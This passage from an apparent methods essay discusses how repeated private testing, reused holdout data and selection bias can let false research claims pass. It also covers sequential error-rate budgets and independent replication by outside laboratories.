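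This protection disappears if the operator can repeat the test in private and publish only a success. A false claim that fails on one new sample has another 5% chance of passing on the next, so the risk builds up just as it does with hidden projects. Reusing the same reserved data is no better, because an agent that adjusts its claim after each failure gradually learns which claims happen to fit that sample.

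The data holder can prevent this by running the tests itself and numbering them. It could allow a 2.5% error rate for the operator's first test and halve the rate for each later one. The rates always add up to less than 5%, so nobody has to limit the number of tests in advance. But late tests become very strict, with a threshold of about 0.16% by the fifth. An operator with several identities could start again at 2.5% under each one, so the holder has to know who is requesting the tests.

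Yamada proposes that the journal send the registered protocol, without the researchers' names, to an outside laboratory, which would run the test instead of the original researchers. He admits that funding is a problem and suggests that universities, funding agencies or journals could pay. The cost may be small for agent research on existing data, but for experiments with people it could easily exceed that of the original study.

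A result can hold up on new data and still reflect selection that happened before the analysis. New pupils from the district the operator chose can confirm a gain that exists only there, and a biased comparison can produce the same bias in every new sample. Testing for either problem requires data from other places, and someone other than the operator should choose them.

Some claims cannot be tested on new data. The finance papers that Gao and Xiao re-analysed reuse 13 natural experiments, such as a change in trading rules, and nobody can repeat those events for a fresh test. A reader who wants to know how many other outcomes researchers tried for such a claim can only check the records.
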